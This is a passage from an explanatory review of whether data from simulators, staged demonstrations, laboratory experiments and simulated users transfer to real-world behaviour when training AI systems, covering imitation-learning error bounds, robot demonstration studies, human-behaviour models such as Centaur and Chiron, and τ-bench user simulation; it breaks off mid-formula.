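Stopping early also keeps the language model's answers similar to those on which the developer measured agreement. In the example, that could keep the standard deviation of polish close to 1, where choosing by r helps users. But if the standard deviation is already 3 before training, stopping early only reduces the harm. Choosing the best of four answers would leave users 0.7 points worse off, compared with 1.7 for the best of 100. When the standard deviation is 1, choosing from only four answers would give up more than half of the benefit, since users would gain 0.7 points instead of 1.7.

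A developer also can't use the formula to find out which of these situations applies, because it takes the labels as a guide to the true reward. Fresh data and limited optimisation therefore protect well against a reward model that mispredicts annotators' judgements, but only partly against annotators being wrong about what users want. Meta set its ceiling on reward-model win rates only after real users had chatted less with version 12.

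## Do demonstrations from simulators and staged tasks transfer to real ones?

In imitation learning, an AI learns to copy what people did in recorded demonstrations, without using a reward model. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. If people behaved oddly because they were in a simulator or performing a set task, the AI will copy that too. Imitation can also go wrong when the demonstrator behaved normally, but the fix for that problem does not correct unnatural demonstrations.

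### How small errors compound

Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of someone who always kept to the middle of the lane. If a small steering error takes it closer to the edge than the demonstrator ever went, it has no example of how to get back, so it is likely to make another error and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation learning breaks the standard machine learning assumption that each case is independent of the last, because an imitator's actions partly determine what it will face next.

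Ross and Bagnell also worked out how much this can cost. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound, apart from a constant factor, as:

extra cost ≤ min(H, εH²)

Here H is the number of steps in the task, each of which can cost at most 1, and ε is the probability that the imitator wrongly guesses the demonstrator's action at a given step. H is squared because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to make its first mistake and more steps on which that mistake can add to the cost. For example, a car that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving its lane at each step and never returns would spend an average of about 5 steps outside the lane in a 100-step drive, and about 19 in a 200-step drive. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

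According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell showed that their method of analysis can't give behaviour cloning a better guarantee than this. The worst case is more serious when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't help.

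The usual remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations that the imitator's own mistakes lead to. In DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the imitator drives while an expert indicates what they would do at each moment, and the imitator then trains on those answers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists many experiments in which such interactive methods had advantages over behaviour cloning. However, these methods can make the expert's job more artificial, because the expert may have to steer a car that doesn't respond.

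None of this helps if people brake earlier in a simulator than they do on the road. An AI could copy them without a single error, so that ε is zero, and still brake too early. The difference between the AI and an ordinary driver has two parts:

total gap = (ordinary driver − recorded driver) + (recorded driver − AI)

Each term stands for how well that driver does on a real road. Ross and Bagnell's bound covers only the second bracket, which shrinks as developers collect more demonstrations. The first bracket stays the same no matter how many people drive in the same simulator. It can be negative if the simulator makes people drive better than usual.

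The two problems can make each other worse. Someone who drives more carefully than usual because they are being recorded rarely drifts towards the edge of the lane, so the AI gets even fewer examples of how to recover.

### Driving in a simulator

Driving is the best-studied case, because researchers can measure speed, lane position and mistakes both in a simulator and on the road. They say a simulator has absolute validity if people drive in it as they do on the road, for example at the same speed. It has relative validity if a change in conditions affects their driving in the same direction as it does on the road. If a narrower lane slows drivers from 80 to 70 kilometres per hour on the road, and from 95 to 85 in the simulator, the simulator has relative but not absolute validity.

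Relative validity is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether narrower lanes slow traffic, but not for behaviour cloning, because the AI would learn to drive at 95. A developer could subtract 15 from every recorded speed, but only after measuring speeds on the road, and only if the difference were the same everywhere.

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019) reviewed 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with driving on real roads. Simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and neither in a third. Fewer simulators are likely to be adequate for imitation, which requires absolute validity. Some claims of absolute validity may also be overstated, because a small study can easily miss a real difference in speed.

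*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* found that more realistic simulators were not reliably more valid. Wynne and colleagues say that the relationship between the two "is not straightforward", so a developer can't assume that a moving cabin and better graphics will make people drive normally. They also criticise the field's reporting and ask researchers to give more detail about the simulated roads, the statistical results and the evidence that the simulator is valid.

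*Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* shows that a simulator can pass several tests and still be a poor guide to how individuals drive. Thirty experienced drivers used two simulators and took a road test with an expert assessor. They performed similarly in both simulators, and harder scenarios had the expected effects, but their performance in the simulators had little relationship to their mistakes on the road. A developer who only compared the two simulators might have trusted both.

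With only 30 drivers, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Even on the road, drivers who made one type of mistake were not especially likely to make other types. As with generosity in economic games, part of the problem may be that people are inconsistent, not that the simulator is artificial. This matters less to a developer who pools data from many drivers than to one who wants to copy the best driver.

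Recordings from real roads avoid the artificiality of a simulator, but they can go out of date as driving conditions change. For example, drivers might learn that automated cars always brake for them and start pulling out into smaller gaps. A car trained on recordings from before automated cars were common would have few examples of how to respond.

### Remote control and the human hand

Robot developers record demonstrations in several ways. A person can control the robot remotely, usually in a laboratory. They can also do the task without a robot, either holding a gripper like the robot's with cameras attached or wearing a camera while they use their bare hands. The last two methods are portable, so people can record in kitchens, shops and offices.

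Equipment strongly affects what demonstrators can do. *FOMI* (2026) describes a device that lets people feel the force of their grip, and compares it with other equipment on delicate tasks. Three operators each spent three ten-minute sessions picking up a fragile chip. They succeeded in 198 of 226 attempts with the handheld version of the device, 65 of 97 when using it to control a robot remotely, and 2 of 94 with a virtual-reality controller. Their skill presumably stayed the same, so a failed demonstration, or a slow and hesitant one, may reflect the controller more than how people pick things up.

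These habits can carry over to the robot. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) compares robots trained on handheld recordings with robots trained on remote-control recordings. In tests of one model, the robot trained on handheld recordings made larger and smoother movements with fewer pauses, while the other tended to make a series of small corrections. When inserting an object into a box, however, the robot trained on handheld recordings succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the other. It often grasped the object decisively and then needed several attempts if the contact was poor. With 40 trials each, the difference in success could easily be chance, but awkward remote control may still supply examples of recovery that fluent demonstrations lack.

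Natural human movement also doesn't fully suit a robot. *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that differences between how people and robots move can limit what a robot learns, even when the recording tracks the person's hands accurately. A demonstration therefore has to suit the robot's body as well as represent the task.

### Do recordings from homes and workplaces help?

Robots trained on remote-control data from a single place often work only there. In *HumDex* (2026), a robot trained on 50 remote-control recordings learned to pick up a bread roll. In every recording, the roll was in the same position on a plain table. The robot succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts under those conditions, but in only 9 to 12 of 30 when the researchers changed them.

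In *EgoHumanoid*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-metre humanoid robot to put a pillow on a bed, throw away rubbish, carry a toy to another table and load a shopping cart. To test whether recordings from outside the laboratory would help, they compared two versions of the robot. One learned from 100 remote-control recordings of each task in a laboratory. The other learned from those plus 300 recordings of people wearing a headset, motion trackers and a camera while doing the same task in places such as homes, shops and outdoor spaces.

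Two other projects made similar comparisons. *DexPort* (2026) added 1,000 handheld recordings from an apartment and various office tables to the training data for a robot hand. *In-N-On* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) added a large collection of human recordings to robot data for several tasks, including assembling a burger.

| Test | Original data | With added recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid tasks in the laboratory (Shi and colleagues) | 59% | 78% |
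| Humanoid tasks in other places (Shi and colleagues) | 31% | 82% |
| Picking and placing among distracting objects (*DexPort*) | 40% | 87% |
| Picking and placing unfamiliar objects (*DexPort*) | 20% | 73% |
| Burger assembly, familiar conditions (Cai and colleagues) | 58% | 67% |
| Burger assembly, new conditions (Cai and colleagues) | 17% | 58% |

Shi and colleagues' figures are average scores that give credit for partly finished tasks, and the others are success rates. Each burger result comes from only 12 attempts. Still, where the researchers tested both familiar and new conditions, the added recordings helped much more in the new ones.

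Part of the improvement must come from having more data. To isolate the effect of recording in more places, Shi and colleagues kept the number of recordings fixed and changed only the number of places they came from. They then tested the robot on rubbish disposal in a place that appeared in none of the recordings. Its score was 57.5 with laboratory data alone, 75 with human recordings from one or two other places, and 82.5 with recordings from three. The main comparison was easier because the human recordings included the "other places" where the robot was tested.

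These gains come mostly from recordings that cover a wider range of rooms, objects and lighting, which corrects covariate shift. The recordings don't show how people behave when nobody has asked for a demonstration, because Shi and colleagues' volunteers were performing set tasks in a home or shop. For the burger task, Cai and colleagues suggest that fast-food workers could wear recording devices during their ordinary work, but only as a possibility. A worker in a lunchtime rush might take shortcuts, reach across a colleague or start two burgers at once, which a person assembling one burger for a robot has no reason to do.

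Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, came closer to comparing staged with natural behaviour. They trained a robot arm on six tasks, such as stacking and pouring, using a small amount of robot data either alone or with one of two collections of human video. One collection contained 145 hours of hand movements recorded in a laboratory, and the other contained 28 hours of people cooking, with no attempt to make them move like robots. The robot succeeded 12.0 per cent of the time without human video, 19.4 per cent with the laboratory video and 41.5 per cent with the cooking video.

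Li and colleagues think the variety of scenes in the cooking videos explains their advantage. If so, this advantage too comes largely from covering more cases. The natural movements themselves were harder to learn from. When the team used training methods designed for staged recordings, the cooking videos raised the success rate only to between 14.7 and 17.5 per cent. The robot benefited much more when parts of the model could specialise in either human or robot movement. Developers who switch to natural recordings may therefore have to change their training methods too, or they could wrongly conclude that the recordings are useless.

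The comparison may have put the laboratory recordings at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues developed their method for the cooking videos. The cooking was also not fully natural, since each cook wore a camera and had four or five others pointing at them.

### Can portable recordings replace remote control?

*HiFi-UMI* reports that robots trained only on handheld recordings did about as well as robots trained by remote control. The researchers tested three AI models on wiping a stain, folding a shirt, inserting an object and sorting fruit and vegetables, with 160 attempts for each combination of model and data type. Success rates were 51.3 per cent with handheld recordings and 53.8 per cent with remote control for one model, 77.5 and 74.4 per cent for another, and 56.9 and 57.5 per cent for the third. Differences of up to about ten points could be due to chance.

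The result is more impressive because the handheld recordings came from many places but never from the room used for testing, where all the remote-control recordings were made. However, the robots had 3,200 handheld recordings of each task and only about 300 by remote control. On the insertion task, one model succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time with about 300 remote-control recordings, but only 37.5 per cent with 400 handheld ones. It needed between 1,600 and 3,200 handheld recordings to catch up. Each remote-control recording was therefore as useful as several handheld ones in that room, though handheld recordings are much quicker to make.

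In *EgoLoAF* (2026), a humanoid robot scored 73.1 on average after training on video from people wearing cameras, and 74.4 after training on the same number of video frames recorded under remote control. But the version trained on people's video also received information about how hands and objects should meet, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the recordings.

Portable recordings can also fail completely if nothing connects them to the robot's surroundings. In *Dexterity from Smart Lenses* (2025), a robot trained only on recordings from elsewhere failed every attempt at two tasks. Adding human demonstrations from the robot's own scene raised its success rate to 86 per cent on both. The people in the original recordings had worked at surfaces of different heights and held their heads at different angles, which made it hard for the system to work out where objects were in relation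 to the robot, even if the demonstrations themselves were sound.

Precise movements seem to benefit most from combining human recordings with remote-control data. From human recordings alone, Shi and colleagues' robot learned to walk to the right place, but it picked up the toy in the shopping task only 5 per cent of the time. The rate was 15 per cent with remote-control data alone and 60 per cent with both. So researchers may not need to choose between a realistic setting and a well-controlled one, at least for robots.

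### Recording people's real computer work

AI agents that use a computer can also learn from demonstrations, which a company's employees produce all day. In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). Meta's reason was essentially ecological validity. The company said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, including how they find their way through drop-down menus.

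Meta employees could not opt out of the recording at first. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that by early June, after more than 1,500 people had signed a petition, Meta was letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme because it had left sensitive data exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). In September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) described the programme as suspended. Token Runner found contradictory accounts of whether the recordings had trained any model.

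The tasks were real, but the recording could still have changed how people did them. In the bargaining experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people made different choices when they knew an AI was learning from them. Meta's employees also knew an AI was learning from them, and they had more at stake. In April, Meta had announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. Some employees may have worked more carefully than usual, and others may have been reluctant to show an AI how to do their jobs. Bargaining games are a weak guide to office work, though, and someone who spends all day answering emails may soon forget about the recording.

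Letting employees pause the recording would create another problem if they did so mainly during certain tasks. Someone might pause it before dealing with a complaint about a colleague, or before trying something they weren't sure how to do. The data left to train an AI would then contain too few delicate conversations and too little trial and error.

WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* reports that OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI asked contractors for real work they had already done in current or previous jobs. The contractors had to remove confidential and personal information themselves. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that they were to include the original request with the finished file, such as a presentation or code. WIRED says the purpose was to evaluate AI models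 against a human baseline, while Outlook Business says OpenAI would also use the material for training.

If contractors upload work they finished before they heard of the project, the prospect of training an AI can't have influenced how they did it, which is an advantage over recording people as they work. But they choose what to upload, and they will probably choose work that turned out well. A finished presentation also leaves out the abandoned drafts and the searches for missing figures, so an agent can't learn the task from it step by step. Removing private details can make what remains hard to understand. If the removed details include a client's recent loss of its largest customer, for example, an AI might learn to cut a marketing budget in half for no apparent reason.

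## Do models of human behaviour built from experiments predict people elsewhere?

An AI that works alongside people has to predict what they will do. Developers can train a model of human behaviour and use it as the AI's prior for these predictions. Psychology experiments are a convenient source of training data because researchers record each choice and exactly what the participant saw before making it. Models trained on these records predict new participants in familiar experiments well, but they predict new experiments less reliably. Very few tests have compared their predictions with what people do outside experiments and surveys.

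### Choices between gambles

Most people would rather have nothing for certain than toss a coin to win or lose $100, although the two options are worth the same on average. Prospect theory, the best-known account of such choices, gives a gamble A the value:

V(A) = Σ π(pᵢ) u(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a possible payoff and pᵢ is its probability. The function u turns a payoff into how good or bad it feels, and π turns a probability into the weight it gets in the decision. If losing $100 feels twice as bad as winning $100 feels good, and each outcome gets a weight of one half, the coin toss is worth 50 − 100 = −50, so people refuse it. A second formula turns values into choices:

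P(A chosen over B) = σ(η(V(A) − V(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with one addition, η, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. If η is zero, they choose at random.

Researchers had usually tested such theories on a few dozen pairs of gambles, too few to train a neural network. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, offered two solutions. One was to train a network on an existing psychological theory's predictions for about 100,000 invented problems, then adjust it with a small amount of human data. The other was a much larger dataset, now called choices13k, with more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 problems. They noted that good predictions of human choice could help developers build AI agents better aligned with people's preferences.

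In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, published two years later, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems to search for a better theory. They trained a series of networks, each with fewer built-in assumptions than the last. A network that learned only the function u predicted the gamble most people preferred correctly in 81.4 per cent of new problems. Learning π as well raised this to 82.3 per cent. A network with no built-in theory, which could judge each gamble in light of the other, reached 84.8 per cent.

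Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that did almost as well, at 84.2 per cent. It switches between two versions of u and two versions of π, depending on the gambles. When one gamble is plainly better than the other, it instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one. Peterson and colleagues confirmed their main findings on 1,000 further problems with new participants. But these participants were also making choices in an experiment, so the check couldn't show whether the model would work in another setting.

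### Online choices were closer to indifference

In 2024, another team tested whether networks trained on choices13k could predict choices made in a laboratory. The laboratory data came from 446 participants at two Israeli universities, who chose between similar gambles. The choices13k participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

Every model predicted choices much better in the dataset it was trained on than in the other one. A network trained on the laboratory data had a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and about 17 points on the online problems. Although the online dataset was far larger, the networks trained on it didn't predict laboratory choices consistently better than simpler methods did.

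The two groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better. Suppose gamble A pays $10 or $20 with equal probability, while gamble B pays $10 or $15. A is at least as good as B whatever happens. In such problems, the share of participants who chose the better gamble was usually 84 to 100 per cent in the laboratory and 62 to 97 per cent online. Across the whole dataset, online choices were closer to an even split.

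To see whether extra randomness could explain this, the team adjusted the laboratory network's predictions. They assumed that a fraction g of online participants guessed, and that the others made the same choices as laboratory participants but less reliably:

online share = g/2 + (1 − g) σ(f × ln(p / (1 − p)))

Here p is the share the laboratory network predicts, and f is below 1 if people choose less reliably. The best fit had g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. The adjustment has a large effect on the most one-sided predictions.

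| Laboratory prediction | Prediction after adding noise |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 82% |

With only these two extra numbers, the laboratory network's typical error on the online data fell from about 16 points to 12. This closed more than half of the gap in squared error between it and the networks trained on online data.

The fit would look much the same whether 28 per cent of the online participants were always guessing or everyone guessed 28 per cent of the time, because the datasets record only the share of people who chose each gamble. It also doesn't show that being online caused the difference, since the laboratory participants were students in another country, received more money, and faced each problem 25 times instead of 10. Nobody gave the same people both versions, so the effects of who took part can't be separated from those of the circumstances.

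Like annotators' random choices, the extra noise doesn't change which gamble the majority prefers, but it greatly affects predictions of how many people will make a bad choice. If a company offers two tariffs and one is clearly worse, the laboratory network might predict that 5 per cent of customers will take the worse one, while the adjusted version would predict 24 per cent.

Neither dataset shows which figure is closer to ordinary life. Laboratory participants sometimes ignore instructions too, and in one comparison crowdworkers did better on an attention check. Field evidence suggests that even the online figure can be too low. In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) found that most employees at a large American company chose a health insurance plan that was worse than another they were offered. Insurance plans are much harder to compare than two short gambles, so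 the setting isn't the only difference. But a developer who treated the laboratory network as accurate and the online choices as merely noisy could be badly wrong about real customers.

### Centaur

Gambles are a narrow part of human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one model that could predict people's behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and turned each participant's session into text to create a dataset called Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on this dataset to predict the participants' responses.

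Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants to test Centaur on, and also tested it on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. In the first new experiment, people had to work out which choices led to rewards in a story about magic carpets. Psych-101 included a version about spaceships looking for treasure. In the second, people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, while similar experiments in the training data had offered two. The third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101, using questions based on a law school admission test.

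The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the response a person made, calculated from the average log-likelihoods. The percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New task structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
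| New domain | 19% | 15% | None tested |

Centaur did best in every row. Its lead on the new task structure is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised model had been trained on a task with two options and did barely better than guessing among three. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six other experimental tasks, including moral decisions and economic games.

All these tests used experiments and questionnaires. Replacing spaceships with magic carpets shows that Centaur didn't depend on particular words, but the participants were still solving a puzzle that a researcher had set. In most of the tests, Centaur's input also included the same person's earlier choices in the session, a record that an AI assistant doesn't have for a new user. In a harder test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sessions by itself in three experiments, and the results resembled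 the range of strategies that people use, but these were also laboratory experiments.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 consists largely of experiments on learning and decision-making, that its participants come mostly from rich Western countries, and that it leaves out tasks that can't be put into words. Those tasks include much of the behaviour a robot or a self-driving car would need to predict.

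### What critics of Centaur object to

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything about the mind. A psychological theory rules out some results. For example, no serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the true one. They therefore recommend using Centaur where mistakes do little harm, conditions are stable and little depends on extrapolation.

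Whether a model explains the mind matters for transfer between settings, even if a developer only wants correct predictions. A theory of why people choose as they do gives some grounds for predicting what they will do when the stakes rise or nobody is watching. If a model has only learned regularities, it lacks those grounds, and someone has to test it in each new setting.

Their other objection is that Centaur and the participants did different tasks. In one experiment, people saw a colour on a screen and had to press a button quickly or refrain from pressing it. Centaur is given a sentence naming the colour and predicts the text that describes the response. Nobody has given people the text version to see whether they would respond the same way. Researchers turned behaviour into an experiment and then turned the experiment into text, so Psych-101 is two steps away from ordinary life.

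Other critics suspected that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without using any information about the task. In earlier tests on a few experiments, Centaur kept much of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the participant's previous choices. A model that relies on past choices in this way would predict poorly in a new setting where old habits no longer apply.

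Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this suspicion more thoroughly, using smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They removed parts of the text and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − loss with text removed) / (ln k − loss with full text)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the loss from guessing evenly among them. With two responses, ln k is 0.69. If removing some text raises the loss from 0.45 to 0.49, R is about 0.84, so about 84 per cent of the advantage over even guessing remains.

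When Oh and Gobet removed the instructions, R averaged 0.84 across 27 experiments. It fell to −0.12 when they also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "some points", and to −0.26 when they left only the previous choices. The models therefore relied heavily on the content of the experiments, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism.

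The size of the drop probably exaggerates how much the models relied on the missing information. A negative R means the models did worse than guessing, and missing information alone wouldn't make a well-calibrated model do that. The vague text was unlike anything in their training, and Oh and Gobet didn't retrain the models on it. A model trained only on previous choices might have done considerably better.

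### Familiar and unfamiliar experiments

Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Size made little difference among the eight models they compared most closely, which gave people's actual responses a typical probability of 58 to 60 per cent.

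On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 36 and 45 per cent. The lower scores may partly reflect harder experiments, but the wider spread shows that models that perform similarly on familiar tasks can differ a lot on new ones. A developer who chose the cheapest model because it did well on held-out participants would end up with one of the worst for unfamiliar tasks.

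The benefit of training on experiments also became less certain. On familiar experiments, all 14 trained models beat the best language model without such training, but only three beat it on new experiments. This comparison puts the smaller models at a disadvantage, because the model without such training had 14 billion parameters, but it shows that general knowledge from ordinary text can improve predictions more than millions of recorded choices from other experiments.

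Adding participants to the same experiments wouldn't help much, since each doubling of the data improved the largest model by less than the previous doubling. Oh and Gobet think a wider variety of experiments would be more useful, though they didn't test this. They took their 18 new experiments from Psych-201, which succeeds Psych-101 and is 3.5 times as large. Their results therefore show how performance falls from one experiment to another, but don't directly measure how well the models predict behaviour in ordinary life.

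### Crowds are easier to predict than individuals

A model that describes a population well may still predict its individual members poorly. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in 20 language models, using human data mostly from economic games and an online personality survey. Centaur ranked second at matching the spread of responses across a population, but 18th at predicting individuals.

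The general-purpose models had the opposite weakness, in that they tended to give a typical person's answer too often. Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting individuals and came third on populations, but its responses varied only about half as much as people's. Among the leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of responses was between 53 and 70 per cent of the human figure, compared with 93 per cent for Centaur.

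Even the best predictions of individuals were poor. The best accuracy on survey answers was 32.4 per cent when models were given only a person's demographic details, and 49 per cent when they were given all of the person's other answers. In the games, where responses ran from 0 to 100, the lowest average error was 17.7 points when models were given the person's earlier rounds, and 24.8 points when they were given only the person's play in other games.

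Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on a mixture of games, surveys and research papers. This improved the models' match to populations by 46 to 63 per cent, but their predictions of individuals by only 4 to 12 per cent. This resembles the earlier finding that laboratory studies are a much better guide to average effects than to what one person will do in the field. Here, though, the games and surveys supplied both the training data and the tests, so a change from laboratory to field can't explain the weak predictions of individuals.

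Chiron, a model released in November 2026, uses a wider range of data. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 published social science experiments. Journals usually report averages and standard deviations but not each participant's answers, so the individual answers used for these experiments were partly invented: Ye and colleagues had language models generate answers, then edited them until the overall results matched the published human ones.

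They then tested Chiron on 15 other experiments. It predicted the direction of 90.5 per cent of the effects, compared with 79 to 83 per cent for four general-purpose models. The models differed much more on the size of effects, because of the lack of variety that Huang and colleagues measured. Ye and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect looks too large when the simulated people vary too little.

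Suppose a message raises people's ratings by half a point and the standard deviation is 1.25 points, so the effect size is 0.4. If a language model predicts the same increase but its simulated people give nearly identical ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size becomes 2. Chiron's estimates of effect sizes were off by an average of 0.22. Those of three leading general-purpose models were off by 1.25 to 3.9, which is too inaccurate for judging whether an effect is large enough to matter.

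Chiron was also better at identifying treatments that had no significant effect, with 14 correct cases compared with two to five for the general-purpose models, but it found only 20 of the real effects, while the others found 29 to 31.

Chiron comes closest of these models to using behaviour from ordinary life, because some of its data are blogs and social media posts that people wrote for their own reasons. In one training task, an AI picked out habits that bloggers had mentioned, hid some of them, and had Chiron predict the hidden ones from the rest. But these habits were self-reported, and the AI also wrote the questions. The other targets were mostly questionnaire answers or labels attached to the writing, and the experiments used written scenarios. Ye and colleagues don't report comparing Chiron's predictions with behaviour observed in the field, and they say that researchers should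 still confirm findings with real people.

### Survey experiments and field experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The predictions were less accurate for several very large studies that compared many treatments at once, particularly for field experiments that encouraged people to exercise or get vaccinated.

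The setting may explain only part of the drop. The large studies often compared many similar messages with the same aim, and it is hard to rank twenty text messages about a flu vaccine in any setting. But survey answers are also unusually easy for a language model to predict, because the participant reads some text and picks an answer, which is nearly the same task as the model's. Someone who receives a reminder to go to the gym may have a sick child, a broken car or no wish to go, and the reminder contains none of this information.

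### Training an AI with a model of its partner

Errors in predicting human behaviour matter when developers train an AI to work with a model of people and then have it work with real people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and must make and serve as much soup as possible before time runs out.

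Developers often train game-playing AIs by having them play with copies of themselves. In a cooperative game, this can produce habits that work only with the copy. For example, an AI might always leave onions on one counter and wait for its partner to collect them, while a human partner keeps walking to the onion supply. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an AI to cooperate with that model. This AI worked better with real people than AIs trained with copies of themselves did.

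So a rough model of people, built from a modest number of recordings, was much better than assuming that people play like the AI. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found another way to improve cooperation, without training on human data. They trained an AI with a varied group of artificial partners, including unskilled ones saved early in their own training. This AI cooperated better with people than one trained with an imitation of human players.

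One reason may be that an imitation model's small errors compound. Such a model also tends to represent one typical way of playing, whereas a varied group of artificial partners prepares the AI for several. This is encouraging when human data come from the wrong setting, because an AI that can cope with many kinds of partner depends less on an accurate model of any one kind. But the people in both studies had agreed to play a short game. A cook in a real kitchen might stop to answer the phone or change the menu halfway through, and artificial partners would prepare the AI for this only if some of them did something similar.

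### Inferring what people want

An AI can also use a model of human choice to work out people's goals from their behaviour. If someone chooses a quiet hotel over a central one 80 per cent of the time, the AI's estimate of how much more they value the quiet one depends on its assumption about how reliably people choose what they prefer.

An AI that has learned from the online gamblers can overestimate the preferences of a user who chooses as reliably as the laboratory participants, with η at 1. If this user chooses the quiet hotel 80 per cent of the time, it is worth 1.4 units more to them. The AI would infer a difference of 3.8 units, because it assumes extra noise that would partly hide a stronger preference. If the user chose the quiet hotel 90 per cent of the time, no preference could account for it under the AI's assumptions, because even an overwhelming one would produce a share of only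 86 per cent.

Using the wrong model also changes the estimated trade-offs. Suppose the same user picks the cheaper of two similar rooms 65 per cent of the time. Quietness matters to them 2.2 times as much as this saving under the right model, but appears to matter 2.7 times as much under the wrong one, so the AI might book a more expensive room than the user would want.

These errors leave the order of the user's preferences intact, but a systematic mistake can be worse. If drivers brake early because they know a car is learning from them, an AI that assumes they are simply pursuing their goals will conclude that they value long gaps between cars. It could then plan journeys around a preference the drivers don't have.

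Observing more behaviour doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of making decisions. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. An AI can't tell which from the games alone, so it has to assume something about how people make decisions.

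Some errors in a model of human choice distort the goal inferred from a person's behaviour more than others. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in the worst case, a tiny error in the model can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal. It also identifies plausible conditions under which the error in the goal grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Under those conditions, improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes exact. Developers still need to know roughly how large the model's error is for the people who will use the system, and they can't learn that by testing it on more laboratory participants.

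### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a human user, so that developers can train or test an AI agent over thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated user is told, for example, to book a particular flight, and chats with an agent that can look up and change records for an airline or a shop. A program then checks whether the final records are correct.

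In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 crowdworkers with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They tended to give all the relevant details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, where a person would have objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

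To score each simulator, Zhou and colleagues compared how often simulated and real users did various things, such as expressing emotion or repeating themselves. For each behaviour, with M as the simulator's rate and H as the human rate:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

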